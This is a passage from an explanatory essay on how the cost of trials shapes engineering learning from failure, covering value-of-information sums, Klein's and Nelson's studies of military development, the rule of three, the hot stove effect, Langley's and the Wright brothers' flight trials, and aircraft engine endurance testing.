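# How the Cost of Experiments Shapes What Engineers Learn from Failure

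## What a trial costs and what it can teach

Engineers seldom know in advance whether a new design will work. They calculate what they can, then test the design by putting a model in a wind tunnel, running an engine on a stand, flying a prototype or releasing a program to its users. A trial is any attempt whose outcome can show whether a design works. Many trials end in failure, and engineers learn a good part of what they know from those failures. How much they learn this way depends heavily on what a trial costs. A team that can afford a thousand attempts works differently from one that can afford three, and the two may well end up with different beliefs about what is dangerous.

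Economists began studying the subject in the 1950s, when the United States was paying for jet fighters and missiles whose development almost never went to plan. Statisticians and organisational researchers have since added their own tools. The subject also bears on the claim that artificial intelligence can become safe as aviation did, by learning from its accidents.

### Four quantities

People who call an experiment "expensive" may mean either the cost of a trial or the cost of a failure. The cost of a trial is the money, time and risk involved in making one attempt, whether or not it fails. The cost of a failure is the damage done when an attempt goes wrong, including harm to people outside the project. Either can be high when the other is low. Running a jet engine on a shielded test stand costs a great deal but hurts nobody if the engine bursts. A change to widely used software costs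 almost nothing to release but can do damage in thousands of places at once.

Feedback delay is the time between a design choice and the evidence that it was right or wrong. Burton Klein (1962) wrote in *The Decision Making Problem in Development* that a piece of military equipment usually took five to ten years to develop and put into service, and some early choices are not really tested until the end of that period. Diagnosability is how clearly a failure shows its cause. Klein, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, reported that experts evaluating a test programme often could not agree on what had caused a major malfunction. A team that cannot identify the cause learns very little from the money it spent on the trial.

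Most failures differ only in how much they cost. An unrecoverable failure is different in kind, because it causes harm that nobody can undo or rules out another trial, which trial and error depends on.

### When a test is worth its price

Suppose a project costs 100 and returns 200 if the design works and nothing if it doesn't. The engineers think it will work with probability 0.6, so building without a test gains 0.6 × 200 − 100 = 20 on average. Now suppose an error-free test could show beforehand whether the design works. The engineers would build only after a good result, gaining 100 with probability 0.6 and losing nothing otherwise, for an average of 60 before paying for the test. The test is therefore worth at most 40, which equals the 0.4 chance of avoiding a loss of 100. If it costs more than that, it is rational to skip it and build untested, though this may look reckless from outside.

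Real tests are sometimes wrong. The lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a course on engineering decisions, treat the value of perfect information as a ceiling on the value of any test, and put a test's value at zero if the engineer would make the same decision whatever the result. In the example, a test that passes 90 per cent of good designs and 20 per cent of bad ones raises the average from 20 to 46, so it is worth 26. A poorer test, which passes 60 per cent of good designs and 50 per cent of bad ones, is worth nothing, because even after a bad result the design has about a 55 per cent chance of working. That is above the 50 per cent at which the project breaks even, so the engineer builds anyway.

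So far the sums include only the engineer's own money. Suppose a failure also does 300 of damage to people with no stake in the project, and the engineer doesn't have to pay for it. The perfect test is still worth only 40 to the engineer, who will build without it if its price is 50. Counting everyone, the average result is then a loss of 100 (20 − 0.4 × 300), whereas buying the test would have left a gain of 10. An engineer who weighs the project's own costs rationally can therefore still take far too much risk with other people's losses. Calibrated caution, meaning caution in proportion to the probability and size of the harm, requires somebody to count the harm to everyone.

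The cost of a trial also determines how many are worth running. Thomke and Bell (2001), in *Sequential Testing in Product Development*, modelled testing as a way of finding problems before they become expensive to fix. In a simple form of their model, the best number of tests is the square root of the ratio of the avoidable cost to the cost of one test. If the avoidable cost is 10,000 and a test costs 100, a team should run ten tests and spend 1,000 on them. If a test costs 1, the team should run a hundred and spend 100.

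### Klein: development as learning

Klein's paper rests mainly on about fifty case studies of military research and development. It begins with bridge builders, who survey the site, estimate the traffic and stresses, and usually get roughly the bridge they drew. Their problem is to make good use of what they already know, whereas the developers of a fighter plane have to discover their alternatives as they work. Klein concluded that development is essentially a process of learning what new capabilities will cost and how useful they can become.

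Of six recent fighter projects Klein examined, four ended with a different engine from the one the designers had chosen and three with different electronics. Five of the airframes needed extensive modification, and three of the aircraft became essentially different planes. Only one kept both its planned technology and its planned role, and even that plane had lost much of its importance because another fighter was ready first. Klein also looked at 24 weapon systems whose development began after the Second World War. Three kept their first engine, while nine had three or more engines over the course of development.

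Gaps in basic science can't easily explain the unexpected problems in Klein's radar cases, because nearly all the radars developed after the war used principles that engineers understood well by 1945. Yet in ten of the dozen programmes he examined, the developers spent several times as much after the first full-scale test as before it, and the cost of unexpected problems was never negligible. Klein uses the compressor of a jet engine, the part that squeezes the incoming air, to show why this happens. In theory the equations of aerodynamics predict how any compressor design will perform, but in practice engineers could use them to identify only very roughly which characteristics would give the performance they wanted. Some designs that met the criteria for a good compressor turned out well and others badly. Skill and luck helped, but a good compressor usually took a very large amount of experiment.

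Klein argued that the right response to such uncertainty depends on when it can be reduced and at what cost. In his example, a system costs $100 million to develop. If the only way to improve on the first estimates is to spend the whole $100 million, the developer might as well treat those estimates as true and commit to one choice. If spending $15 or $20 million would greatly reduce the uncertainty, it makes more sense to start several candidates and eliminate the weak ones early. Klein thought the first case was rare. Serious trouble could still turn up in a jet engine after its makers had spent $150 million, but a preliminary model built to demonstrate the novel parts, at perhaps $5 to $15 million, allowed much better predictions than a design study alone. In missile work, firing engines on the ground and running guidance systems on sleds taught developers a surprising amount for the money.

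Klein tried to measure this. His sample of eight missile programmes had 35 estimates of the completion date, and the errors shrank fairly continuously in all but one programme. A preliminary analysis of 71 cost estimates for 22 weapon systems gave a similar result. Klein admitted that these samples are small. He also had the impression that the most successful developers tested rough hardware early, but the evidence for this is weaker still, because his team began its study of firms with the successful ones, which were more willing to share information.

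Frederic Scherer, an economist then working on a Harvard study of weapons buying, raised two objections in a comment printed with Klein's paper. In one, he guessed that less than 30 per cent of the overruns in time and cost in Harvard's cases came from technical difficulties that nobody could have foreseen or avoided. He attributed the rest to salesmanship in the first estimates, changes of plan and shortage of funds, among other causes. Klein replied that it is easy to see afterwards what somebody should have known, and that the early estimates were too optimistic by varying amounts, so no standard adjustment could have corrected them. Neither man had enough published cases to settle the matter, partly because of military secrecy.

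Scherer's other objection, which matters more for safety, was that engineers learn different things at different times. They find out early whether a device can work at all and roughly how well it performs, but they usually learn how reliable it is only late in the programme. Klein's own account of reliability work lends this some support. He described engineers running equipment until it breaks, correcting the main causes, and then running it again under harsher conditions. Reliability had probably cost the radar developers more than all their other problems combined. The radar figures are compatible with both views. The first full-scale test came while most of the money was still unspent, which favours Klein, but that was also when the developers discovered how much they had missed. Cheap early trials can rule out a bad compressor, but they are a much poorer guide to how often a finished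 system will fail.

### Several prototypes at once

Richard Nelson, another economist who had worked at RAND, had already made a quantitative case for trying several designs at once. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, describes the fighter-plane example from Nelson's 1961 paper. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Once it flies, its builders learn whether the design is good or poor. It has a 0.4 probability of being good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months, and a 0.6 probability of being poor, in which case finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. If several prototypes fly and at least one is good, the air force finishes a good one.

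With a single prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100, or $90 million. With two, the chance that both are poor is 0.36, and the expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100, or $88 million. The air force saves money even though it will probably throw away one of the aircraft. As in the value-of-information example, the saving comes from a lower chance of being stuck with a poor design. The second prototype cuts that chance by 0.24, and a poor design costs $50 million more to develop than a good one, so the prototype is worth $12 million and costs $10 million. A third would save only $7.2 million in expected development cost, so it is worth buying only if delay also costs money. Nelson assumed that each month of delay cost $1 million.

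| Strategy | Expected cost ($m) | Expected time (months) | Cost plus delay at $1m a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Scherer added the last row. Nelson had left out the option of building one prototype, stopping if it proves poor, and only then starting the next. This is the cheapest option in the table but also the slowest, so the choice between working in sequence and in parallel depends on feedback delay. Diagnosability also matters. In Nelson's example, engineers learn nothing from one prototype that helps them build another. Scherer notes that the case for working in sequence is stronger when a failure does show how to improve the next attempt. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of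 Design Alternatives* (2001) makes the corresponding point that running tests side by side is faster but requires more of them, because the team can't use what it learns from one test in the next.

The model assumes that a prototype reveals its type without error, and it leaves out crashes that kill the pilot. Within those limits, Nelson's conclusion is robust enough. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), his earlier RAND memorandum, recommended parallel work most clearly where the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap relative to the whole system. If a prototype costs $15 million instead of $10 million, even a second one no longer pays for itself on development cost alone.

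### What a clean record proves

A prototype can show whether an aircraft flies. But its safety usually depends on how rarely it fails, and a run of successes is weaker evidence of that than most people expect.

If a single trial fails with probability p, the probability that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. The largest p that remains reasonably compatible with n successes is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so that a record this good would occur only one time in twenty. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which gives the approximate upper 95 per cent limit on the probability of failure after n trials without a failure.

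| Trials without a failure | Upper 95% limit on the probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 30% (exactly, 26%) |
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or 3 in 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003%, or 3 in 1,000,000 |

The approximation is crude for small numbers, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give it for n above 30. They wrote for surgeons, some of whom were then claiming complication rates of zero for keyhole operations. None of the published series they selected contained a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Applying the rule, they found that the records were still compatible with a rate of 4 such injuries per 1,000 operations in one series and 12 per 100 in another. These rates are worst-case limits, not estimates. The limit is higher for a smaller series because there is less evidence, even if the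 operation is no more dangerous.

Engineers can also use the rule to calculate how many trials they need to show that a failure rate is below a given limit. To show by trials alone that a system fails less than once in a million attempts, they need about three million attempts without a failure. At Nelson's $10 million a prototype, even a limit of 1 per cent would take $3 billion and 300 prototypes, each flown once without failure. Where trials are expensive, engineers cannot establish safety by counting successes, so they have to rely on analysis, tests of parts and experience with similar machines. Such evidence can justify a much lower estimate than 3/n, but how much lower depends on the quality of the analysis, which is often in doubt.

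The derivation also depends on assumptions that real records seldom meet. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the trials are independent. A thousand computers running the same program on the same input do not amount to a thousand trials, because a fault that doesn't affect one won't affect any of them. The probability must also stay the same throughout, so the design, the way people use it and the surroundings must not change. Klein observed that new equipment almost invariably ends up working in conditions quite different from those its designers assumed, and a clean record from the old conditions is weak evidence about the new ones. Improvements to the design also violate this assumption. Engineers speak of reliability growth when a failure rate falls because testing exposes faults and they remove them, but strictly speaking the trials of the earlier version were trials of another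 machine. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a success. A near miss, an event that did no serious harm but would have done so in slightly different circumstances, can easily be recorded as a successful flight.

### The hot stove effect

A short record can also make people too cautious. Mark Twain wrote that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never do so again, but will not sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call a general version of this mistake the "hot stove effect". People repeat what has gone well, so they discover when a success was luck, but they stop trying what has gone badly and do not discover when a failure was bad luck. Even people who are not timid by temperament therefore become biased against options that look worse at first than they are, especially risky and novel ones.

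A learner can come to underestimate an option even without refusing to try it again. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives an example in which an option's true average payoff is zero. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average of those two trials is positive, but only once more if it is negative. If the first two trials average +1, the ten further trials are expected to bring the overall average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the one further trial is expected to bring it up only to −2/3. Early bad luck therefore affects the final belief more than early good luck does. With payoffs that typically vary by 1 around their average, 58.7 per cent of learners end up believing the option is worse than it is, and the mean belief is −0.141 instead of zero.

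Denrell gives a formula for the size of the error. With k trials at the start, h more after a good beginning, l more after a bad one, and σ for the spread of the payoffs, the mean belief in this set-up is

−σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)].

If trials become cheap enough for the learner to run five more after a bad beginning instead of one, the error shrinks by roughly three quarters, from 0.141 to about 0.034. If the learner runs as many more trials after a bad beginning as after a good one, the error disappears. Expensive trials increase the error, because a disappointed team has good reason to run few more of them. Better reasoning only partly protects against it. Denrell also considers learners who weigh each observation correctly, using Bayes' theorem. Their bias averages out to zero, but most of them still finish with a belief that is too low, while a minority finish with one that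 is too high.

The experimental evidence comes from people making repeated choices, and Denrell also cites a field study of how company executives take risks. None of this evidence concerns engineers choosing between designs. A team that can examine the wreckage knows more than a subject who has only seen a bad number, and if the team can trace the failure to a faulty valve, it need not reject the whole design. The effect should therefore be strongest where failures are hard to diagnose. It is also unclear whether a team should try to counter the effect. Denrell and March found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning reduces the bias, but it also makes learners persist longer with options that really are bad.

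When failures are rare, a few trials of the same design can make some teams too confident and others too pessimistic. If a hundred teams each make ten trials of a machine that fails on average once in a hundred attempts, about ninety will see no failure, and many of these will think the machine safer than it is. The other ten or so will see at least one failure in ten, a rate at least ten times the true one, and some will give the machine up. Those that give up will never learn that they were unlucky. The confident teams will carry on and eventually learn of their mistake from a failure, which is tolerable if it destroys an engine on a test stand but much less so if there are passengers aboard.

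## Langley and the Wright brothers, 1896–1903

Between 1896 and 1903 two American teams tried to build an aeroplane that could carry a person under its own power. Samuel Langley, a scientist who headed the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, had army money and a staff of mechanics. Wilbur and Orville Wright ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, and paid for their own experiments. Langley's machine fell into the water twice in the autumn of 1903, and the Wrights flew nine days after the second fall.

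The Wrights' and Langley's sides both left detailed accounts of their trials, written partly in self-defence. These accounts give only limited support to the popular moral that lack of money forced the Wrights to experiment sensibly, while Langley's grant allowed him not to.

### Lilienthal's five hours

Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, glided from hills on fixed wings in the early 1890s and kept his balance by shifting his body. Wright and Wright's *The Early History of the Airplane* includes a 1901 talk in which Wilbur estimated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years, ten seconds at a time. That comes to 1,800 glides, close to the 2,000 that popular accounts usually give. Lilienthal crashed and died in the summer of 1896.

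A glide cost Lilienthal almost no money, but any failure could kill him, and the one that did ended his trials. His record suggests a risk of about one in 1,800 per glide, although a single death is a poor basis for a rate. Wilbur thought Lilienthal had practised too little. He reasoned that nobody would think a cyclist safe in a crowded street after five hours' practice in ten-second pieces. The brothers therefore looked for a way to practise for hours at a time, close to the ground.

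### Langley's models

Langley avoided the risk to life by flying models with nobody aboard. *Langley Memoir on Mechanical Flight, Parts I and II* describes steam-driven machines, which Langley called aerodromes, that weighed about 24 pounds without fuel and water and had wings about 13 feet across. A spring-driven car launched them over the Potomac River from the top of a houseboat. The Smithsonian published the memoir in 1911, five years after Langley's death. Charles Manly, the engineer who ran the later experiments, wrote the second part.

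On 6 May 1896 a wire on one of Langley's models caught on the launcher and broke a wing, and the machine settled into the river. Two hours later a second model flew for a minute and a half, circling for about 3,000 feet until its steam ran out. The crew pulled it from the water and flew it again that afternoon for almost exactly as long. In November the repaired first model flew about three-quarters of a mile. Langley believed that no earlier machine of this kind had stayed up for half a minute.

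A failed launch usually left the model wet and in need of some repairs, and the crew could often find the cause. In the summer of 1899 the team flew the models again to test changes for a larger machine. After one model flew in unexpected circles, the crew found that a pin had sheared and let one propeller run faster than the other. On another flight the wind apparently blew down the smokestack and put out the fire. Some failures were harder to interpret. One model reared up twice in a short flight, and Manly discovered afterwards that a workman had secretly stiffened a spring in the tail.

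### From the model to a manned machine

Langley had intended to leave the next stage to others. But President McKinley saw the flying machine as a possible weapon, and the War Department's Board of Ordnance and Fortification granted $25,000 in November 1898 and another $25,000 in December 1899. That money ran out nearly two years before the last launch, and a special Smithsonian fund paid the later costs.

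Simply building the successful model four times as large would have made it too heavy to fly. The model weighed about 30 pounds and carried a 10-pound load. Wings four times as long and four times as wide have 16 times the area, so the designers expected them to lift 16 times the combined weight, or 640 pounds. But a solid body magnified four times in every direction weighs 64 times as much, so the enlarged model would have weighed 1,920 pounds, three times what its wings could lift. The designers therefore budgeted 150 pounds for the man, 200 for the engines, 40 for fuel and tanks, and 250 for everything else. They could meet this budget only by changing materials and shapes, so the large machine was to a great extent a new and untried structure.

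The models were a poor guide to how strong the full-size structure had to be. Langley had made each part as light as possible and strengthened it when it proved too weak. When Manly analysed the models' structure, he found that most parts were working beyond their elastic limit, the stress above which a material no longer springs back fully, and many were close to breaking. He could calculate how much the parts would bear at rest, but not the loads in flight, because a part that bends also changes the forces acting on it. The models had evidently been strong enough for their own flights, but nobody could use them to work out the loads on a wing four times as long.

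An unmanned model could not test a pilot either. Langley wanted an aeroplane that balanced itself, so that in ideal conditions the person aboard would need no special skill. Langley and Manly acknowledged another route, in which the operator first learns to control a glider and adds an engine later. Langley's programme included no gliding, so Manly, who was to be the pilot, would get his first practice at controlling an aeroplane during its first launch.

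The engine caused the longest delay. A New York builder had promised 12 horsepower by the end of February 1899 but could not make his engine work properly, and Langley's team eventually had to build its own. The team's engine produced more than 50 horsepower and weighed only 120 pounds, but the aeroplane was not ready until July 1903.

Langley expected the first launch to fail, and possibly the second, so he had planned to put a dummy aboard instead of a man. By 1903 the team had lost so much time that Manly offered to go himself. He hoped that a pilot could correct errors in the balance and save months of repairs. Langley agreed with great reluctance, and the team risked Manly's life as well as the machine because the machine was so expensive to lose.

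### Two launches

The steam models had hung from an overhead track. A similar launcher for the large machine would have needed a very heavy turntable, so the team stood the aeroplane on top of the launching car and arranged for the front of the track to drop away at release. They first tested the mechanism at one-eighth size in the workshop, where it threw a small model into a sheet. In August 1903 they flew a petrol-powered, quarter-size copy of the aeroplane. Major Montgomery Macomb, an observer for the Board of Ordnance, took the model experiments as proof that the design was correct in principle.

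The full-size machine developed new problems before it left the boat. Weeks of river fog ruined the batteries for the engine and softened the glue in the hollow wing ribs. The team had expected the ribs to get wet and had kept varnished ones under water for more than 24 hours without harm, but the damp air got through the varnish. There was no time to make new ribs, so the crew reglued the old ones and bound them with surgeons' tape.

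On 7 October the car ran down its 60 feet of track in three seconds. Manly felt a shock, found the machine plunging, and moved the tail control as far as it would go, but this had no effect. The aeroplane hit the water about 50 yards from the boat, and he swam clear. When reporters pressed him for an explanation, he told them the balance had been wrong. The foreman then found a metal cap on the launching car stretched out of shape, apparently because a pin on the aeroplane's front post had caught in it. In a photograph taken at launch, the post leans back 30 degrees. The team removed the small lug that had caught, repaired the machine and changed nothing else. They still knew almost nothing about its balance, which was the main thing a first launch should have tested.

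By 8 December Langley was unwilling to draw further on the Smithsonian's fund. The crew found a tug only late in the day, and by the time the aeroplane was ready it was getting dark, with ice in the river and gusts of 12 to 18 miles an hour. Manly decided that it was "now or never". The tail and rear wings collapsed during the launch, and the machine reared up to vertical and fell on its back. Manly was trapped underneath by his jacket but tore himself free. The men on the tug then broke the main frame in two while trying to help, which destroyed much of the evidence. The official photographer's cameras recorded nothing in the poor light, and the only picture of the machine in the air came from a newspaper. A failure in such conditions was always likely to be hard to diagnose, so the launch had little value as a test.

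Newspapers had been hostile since the summer, when Langley kept reporters off the houseboat. *Manned Flight Attempts* describes the machine sliding into the water "like a handful of mortar" at the October launch. Members of Congress attacked the Board of Ordnance for having paid for the project, and in March 1904 the Board declined to pay for more. The work could still have continued, because private investors were willing to fund it if they could later profit from the machine, but Langley refused to commercialise his research. Even so, a failure now did him far more harm than the damage to the machine, because it happened in front of the people who decided whether there would be another trial. Only a few assistants and guests had seen the models fail.

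### Launcher or structure?

Manly blamed the launcher for both failures. His explanation of the October failure is convincing, because he had a deformed part and a photograph to support it. The cause of the December failure is much less clear. The foreman saw the tail dragging on the track about ten feet before the end, and Manly suspected that something connecting it to the frame had broken. If so, part of the aeroplane gave way under the loads of the launch, and its structure was as much at fault as the launcher. Macomb, who watched from about 150 feet away, could not see how the wreck had happened, but he reported that the machine had an exceedingly small margin of safety and could not take any unusual strain.

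Manly defended the structure by writing that its steel frame had barely bent when four men jumped up and down on its middle, and that the frame had survived the fall in December. But the wings and tail, which had to bear quite different loads in flight, were the parts that collapsed. Macomb concluded that only a flight could prove the claim to have built a man-carrying aeroplane, and that this proof was still lacking.

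In 1914 the Smithsonian had Glenn Curtiss, an aircraft builder, restore the machine and try it on a lake at Hammondsport, New York. It made a few short hops off the water, and the Smithsonian later exhibited it as the first aeroplane capable of carrying a man in sustained flight. But Curtiss had added floats and altered the wings and their bracing, and he had an interest in the result because he was in a patent dispute with the Wrights' company. In 1942 the Smithsonian published the list of changes and withdrew its claim. The hops are reasonable evidence that Langley's general arrangement could lift a man, particularly as the floats added weight, but poor evidence that the wings of 1903 would have held, because Curtiss had changed the wings and bracing.

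### Kites and gliders

The Wrights began their trials in October 1900 at Kitty Hawk, on the coast of North Carolina. They planned to tether a glider in a steady wind and fly it as a kite with one of them aboard, so that he could practise for hours close to the ground. According to Lilienthal's table, their 165 square feet of wing would carry a man in a wind of about 21 miles an hour at an angle of 3 degrees, but the glider needed about 25 miles an hour and an angle of nearly 20 degrees. The brothers therefore flew it mostly without a man, working the controls by cords from the ground, and measured its lift and drag under various loads. They also made about a dozen glides, which gave them two minutes of practice in all.

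For 1901 they built a glider of 308 square feet, larger than anyone had thought controllable. It produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, but they made glides of more than 300 feet. Free flight also revealed a problem that the kite had not. They balanced the machine from side to side by twisting the wings, so that one side met the air at a steeper angle and should have risen. But the steeper wing also had more drag. In a glide it slowed down, lost lift and sank, and the machine turned the opposite way from what the kite tests had led them to expect. A fixed vertical fin at the back made this worse. They eventually fixed the problem with a movable rudder that worked together with the twisting of the wings.

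These trials were dangerous as well as discouraging. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments*, the 1901 glider was liable to dive into the ground, and once only the front control surface saved Wilbur. He went home predicting that people would not fly in his lifetime. After two bad seasons, the brothers came close to giving up, and quitting then would have been an instance of the hot stove effect. Octave Chanute, an engineer who had built gliders himself, then invited Wilbur to address a society of engineers in Chicago. Wilbur had to go back over the results to prepare the talk, and once he had publicly doubted Lilienthal's figures, the brothers needed better ones.

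### Weighing small wings

U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Story* gives the formula from which they had designed their gliders. With k for Smeaton's coefficient, V for the speed of the air, A for the area of the wing and c for its lift coefficient, it is

lift = k × V² × A × c.

Smeaton's coefficient, named after an eighteenth-century English engineer, is the pressure, in pounds per square foot, of a one-mile-an-hour wind on a flat plate facing it. Engineers had long accepted a value of 0.005. The lift coefficient compares a wing of a given shape and angle with such a plate, and the brothers took it from Lilienthal. Because the formula multiplies the two coefficients, the brothers could not tell from a glider with too little lift which one was wrong. More full-size trials of the same kind would have been just as hard to diagnose.

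The Wrights fixed a small curved wing and a flat plate to a bicycle wheel, mounted the wheel horizontally on the front of a bicycle, and rode it through Dayton. According to Lilienthal's figures, the forces on the two surfaces should have cancelled, but the wheel turned. The method was too crude for exact measurement, so they built a wind tunnel, a long box 16 inches square inside with a fan at one end.

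Inside the tunnel they placed a balance with two crossbars, one above the other, on swinging arms. The upper bar held the model wing and the lower bar held flat plates facing the wind. The lift of the wing turned the mechanism one way and the drag of the plates turned it back, until it came to rest with the lower arms at an angle a. The brothers then reset the upper arms parallel to the airflow, so that the model's own drag had no leverage. If L is the lift of the wing, D the drag of the plates and d the length of the arms, the turning forces balance when

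L × d = D × d × sin a, or sin a = L / D.

NASA's *Lift Balance*, a page by the US space agency, completes the derivation. The lift of the model is k × V² × A(model) × c. The drag of the plates is k × V² × A(plates), because the coefficient of a flat plate facing the wind is 1. Dividing one by the other removes both k and V², which leaves

c = sin a × A(plates) / A(model).

The plates had a total area of 8 square inches, and most of the models had an area of 6. For a 6-square-inch model, a reading of 30 degrees meant a lift coefficient of 0.5 × 8/6, or about 0.67, regardless of the true value of Smeaton's coefficient or the exact speed of the air. A second balance compared each model's drag with its lift.

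The brothers could now return to their kite and glider measurements, where they knew the lift, area and wind speed, and solve the formula for k. In his 1901 talk, Wilbur had said that the accepted value, 0.005, was at least 20 per cent too high. The brothers settled on about 0.0033, a third below the accepted value. NASA gives the modern value as 0.00326.

That correction explains only part of the missing lift. It reduces the predicted lift to 66 per cent of the original figure, but the glider had produced only about 33 per cent. Wilbur had also found that his wind gauge read nearly 15 per cent too high. Since lift depends on the square of the speed, correcting for this lowers the prediction to about 50 per cent. Much of the remaining gap probably came from using Lilienthal's table for wings of different proportions. To the brothers' surprise, the table itself proved largely correct, as the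 U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission notes.

Accounts disagree on how many wings the brothers tested. NASA reports between 100 and 200 models in quick preliminary tests and about 30 in detailed ones, while the Commission gives about 200 and 38. Wright and Wright mention a great number of preliminary shapes and tabulated measurements for nearly 50, taken every 2½ degrees from 0 to 45, which makes roughly 900 combinations of wing and angle. The brothers cut, hammered and soldered the models from strips of sheet steel in their shop, and one in The Franklin Institute's *Airfoil Collection* has an area of 3 square inches. They could change one feature at a time and learn its effect the same day, which they could not have done with full-size gliders.

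Cheap tests also let the Wrights check results that looked wrong. Their measurements indicated that a square plate felt more pressure at 30 degrees to the wind than at 45, contrary to all earlier work. If this was true, a weather vane made of two plates set 80 degrees apart should not point straight into the wind, because the wind would always push harder on the plate at the smaller angle. They made one, and it swung aside as predicted.

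### Back to full size

The brothers did not treat tunnel tests, which involved no pilot, as a substitute for flying. In September and October 1902 they made nearly 1,000 glides in a glider designed from the new tables, some longer than 600 feet and some in winds of 36 miles an hour. These flights confirmed the measurements and gave the brothers the practice that Lilienthal had lacked.

The Wright brothers' survival is only weak evidence that they had made gliding safe. If each glide had carried Lilienthal's risk of one in 1,800, the chance of completing 1,000 without a death would still have been (1 − 1/1,800)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 57 per cent. Stronger evidence that their method was safer is that they could control the machine in strong winds, and that a wing often crumpled in a bad landing and absorbed the shock. They also placed the powered machine's engine to one side of the pilot so that it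 could not fall on him in a headlong crash.

The engine created loads that neither the wind tunnel nor the gliders could have revealed. The propeller shafts failed repeatedly, each time on the ground. The first set, made of steel tube, proved too weak in the workshop at Dayton. A heavier set showed a flaw on its first run at the camp, and one of those shafts cracked on 28 November 1903. The tubes were many times stronger than a steady pull required, but they had too little spring to absorb the jolts when the engine misfired. Orville went home to make solid shafts of smaller diameter, which caused a delay of about two weeks.

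On 14 December Wilbur let the powered machine climb too steeply from a sloping track. It stalled and came down after three and a half seconds, and repairs took two days. On 17 December the brothers made four flights. The first lasted 12 seconds, and the last lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet. The front control surface was hard to manage, and the last flight ended when the machine pitched into the sand. A gust then overturned it on the ground, ending the season's flights. The brothers still had trouble with steering in 1904 and 1905, when their aircraft sometimes rolled over in a turn whatever the pilot did. They did not fully fix the fault until late September 1905.

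### Did poverty make the Wrights succeed?

The brothers' spending up to the first flight is usually put at about $1,000, a fiftieth of Langley's army grant. They do not give that figure in Wright and Wright, where they write only that the cost "was not great" and that they limited it to what they could afford for recreation. It is best treated as a rough estimate. It leaves out the value of their own labour, and they already had a workshop.

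The popular moral has some support. The brothers disliked the idea of putting "delicate and costly machinery on wings which no one knew how to manage", and gliding let them learn to fly before they put an engine at risk. They could not run a long series of propeller tests, so they spent months working out a theory instead. Their first propellers turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, which they estimated was about a third more than the propellers of Langley or Hiram Maxim, another inventor, had achieved. In this case the cost of trials led them to better analysis.

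The Wrights were hardly poor. They owned a business, employed a skilled machinist and could leave for the coast for weeks at a time. Langley's money didn't prevent him from running good, cheap trials, as his models show, and it bought him a far better engine than the Wrights' motor, which settled at about 12 horsepower. A fraction of his $50,000 would have paid for gliders on which Manly could have practised, and for launches with a dummy. Langley passed over the gliders because he wanted a machine that balanced itself, and gave up the dummy because he was short of time. He was also working for a sponsor who wanted a machine that could carry a man, while the Wrights had taken up flying as a sport and had promised nothing to anyone. When their new machine failed twice in front of reporters near Dayton in 1904, the reporters lost interest and the brothers carried on.

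A later French aeroplane suggests how much the method of testing mattered. In 1907 Louis Blériot built a machine on Langley's general plan and ran it on wheels across a field near Paris. An Italian report that Langley and Manly reprint describes a hop of 30 metres on 12 July and one of 80 metres three days later, which showed that the tail was too heavy. Blériot moved his seat forward, found that he had moved it too far, made it slide, and flew 120 metres. By 6 August he had covered 265 metres, touching the ground once. These trials show how quickly a pilot could correct the balance of such a design when a bad landing broke only a propeller or an axle and he could try again within days. Manly also took them as confirmation that Langley's aeroplane would have flown, but they are weak evidence for that because Blériot's machine was a different structure.

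The comparison between rich and poor inventors is also skewed by survivorship bias, because people remember the modest workshop that succeeded and forget most of those that failed. In their own history of the period, the Wrights name three expensive projects: Langley's, Maxim's, which he abandoned after spending $100,000, and Clément Ader's, which the French government paid for. They also name the gliders of Lilienthal and Percy Pilcher, who both died in their experiments, and of Chanute, who scaled back his work. Including the Wrights' own, that makes three expensive projects and four cheap ones, and only one of the seven succeeded. If all seven had been equally likely to succeed, the chance that the one success would be a cheap project would still have been four in seven.

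## Aircraft engines: running them until they break

The Wrights' propeller shafts failed on the ground in 1903, and the worst delay was about two weeks. The same failure in flight could have killed one of the brothers. To find failures on the ground, engine builders bolt a new engine to a stand and run it harder than a pilot normally would. If something breaks, nobody is aboard, and the parts stay in the building for mechanics to examine. After a crash, investigators may have to search a field for the same parts and work out which damage came before the impact.

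Running an engine on a test stand can still be expensive. In 1939 the US Army Air Corps set aside $75,000 for one 50-hour test of a large Pratt & Whitney engine, according to archival documents compiled in *U.S. Military Aircraft Engine Development, 1935* (McCutcheon, 2024). But a failure on the stand adds little to the cost beyond repairs, so engineers can afford to cause failures deliberately. At a site in Peebles, Ohio, General Electric (GE) feeds hail, dust and geese into its jet engines and sets off small explosions inside them to imitate a blade breaking.

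### A bearing at 33 hours

One test shows the whole cycle of running, breaking and repairing an engine. From September 1925 to April 1926, the US Navy's engine laboratory in Philadelphia ran a Wright J-4A, a 200-horsepower piston engine with nine air-cooled cylinders in a ring. The Navy wanted to know how the engine performed and whether a redesigned master connecting rod, which links the pistons to the crankshaft, would last. *Wright J-4A Endurance Tests* (McCutcheon, 2024) gives the details from the Navy's report.

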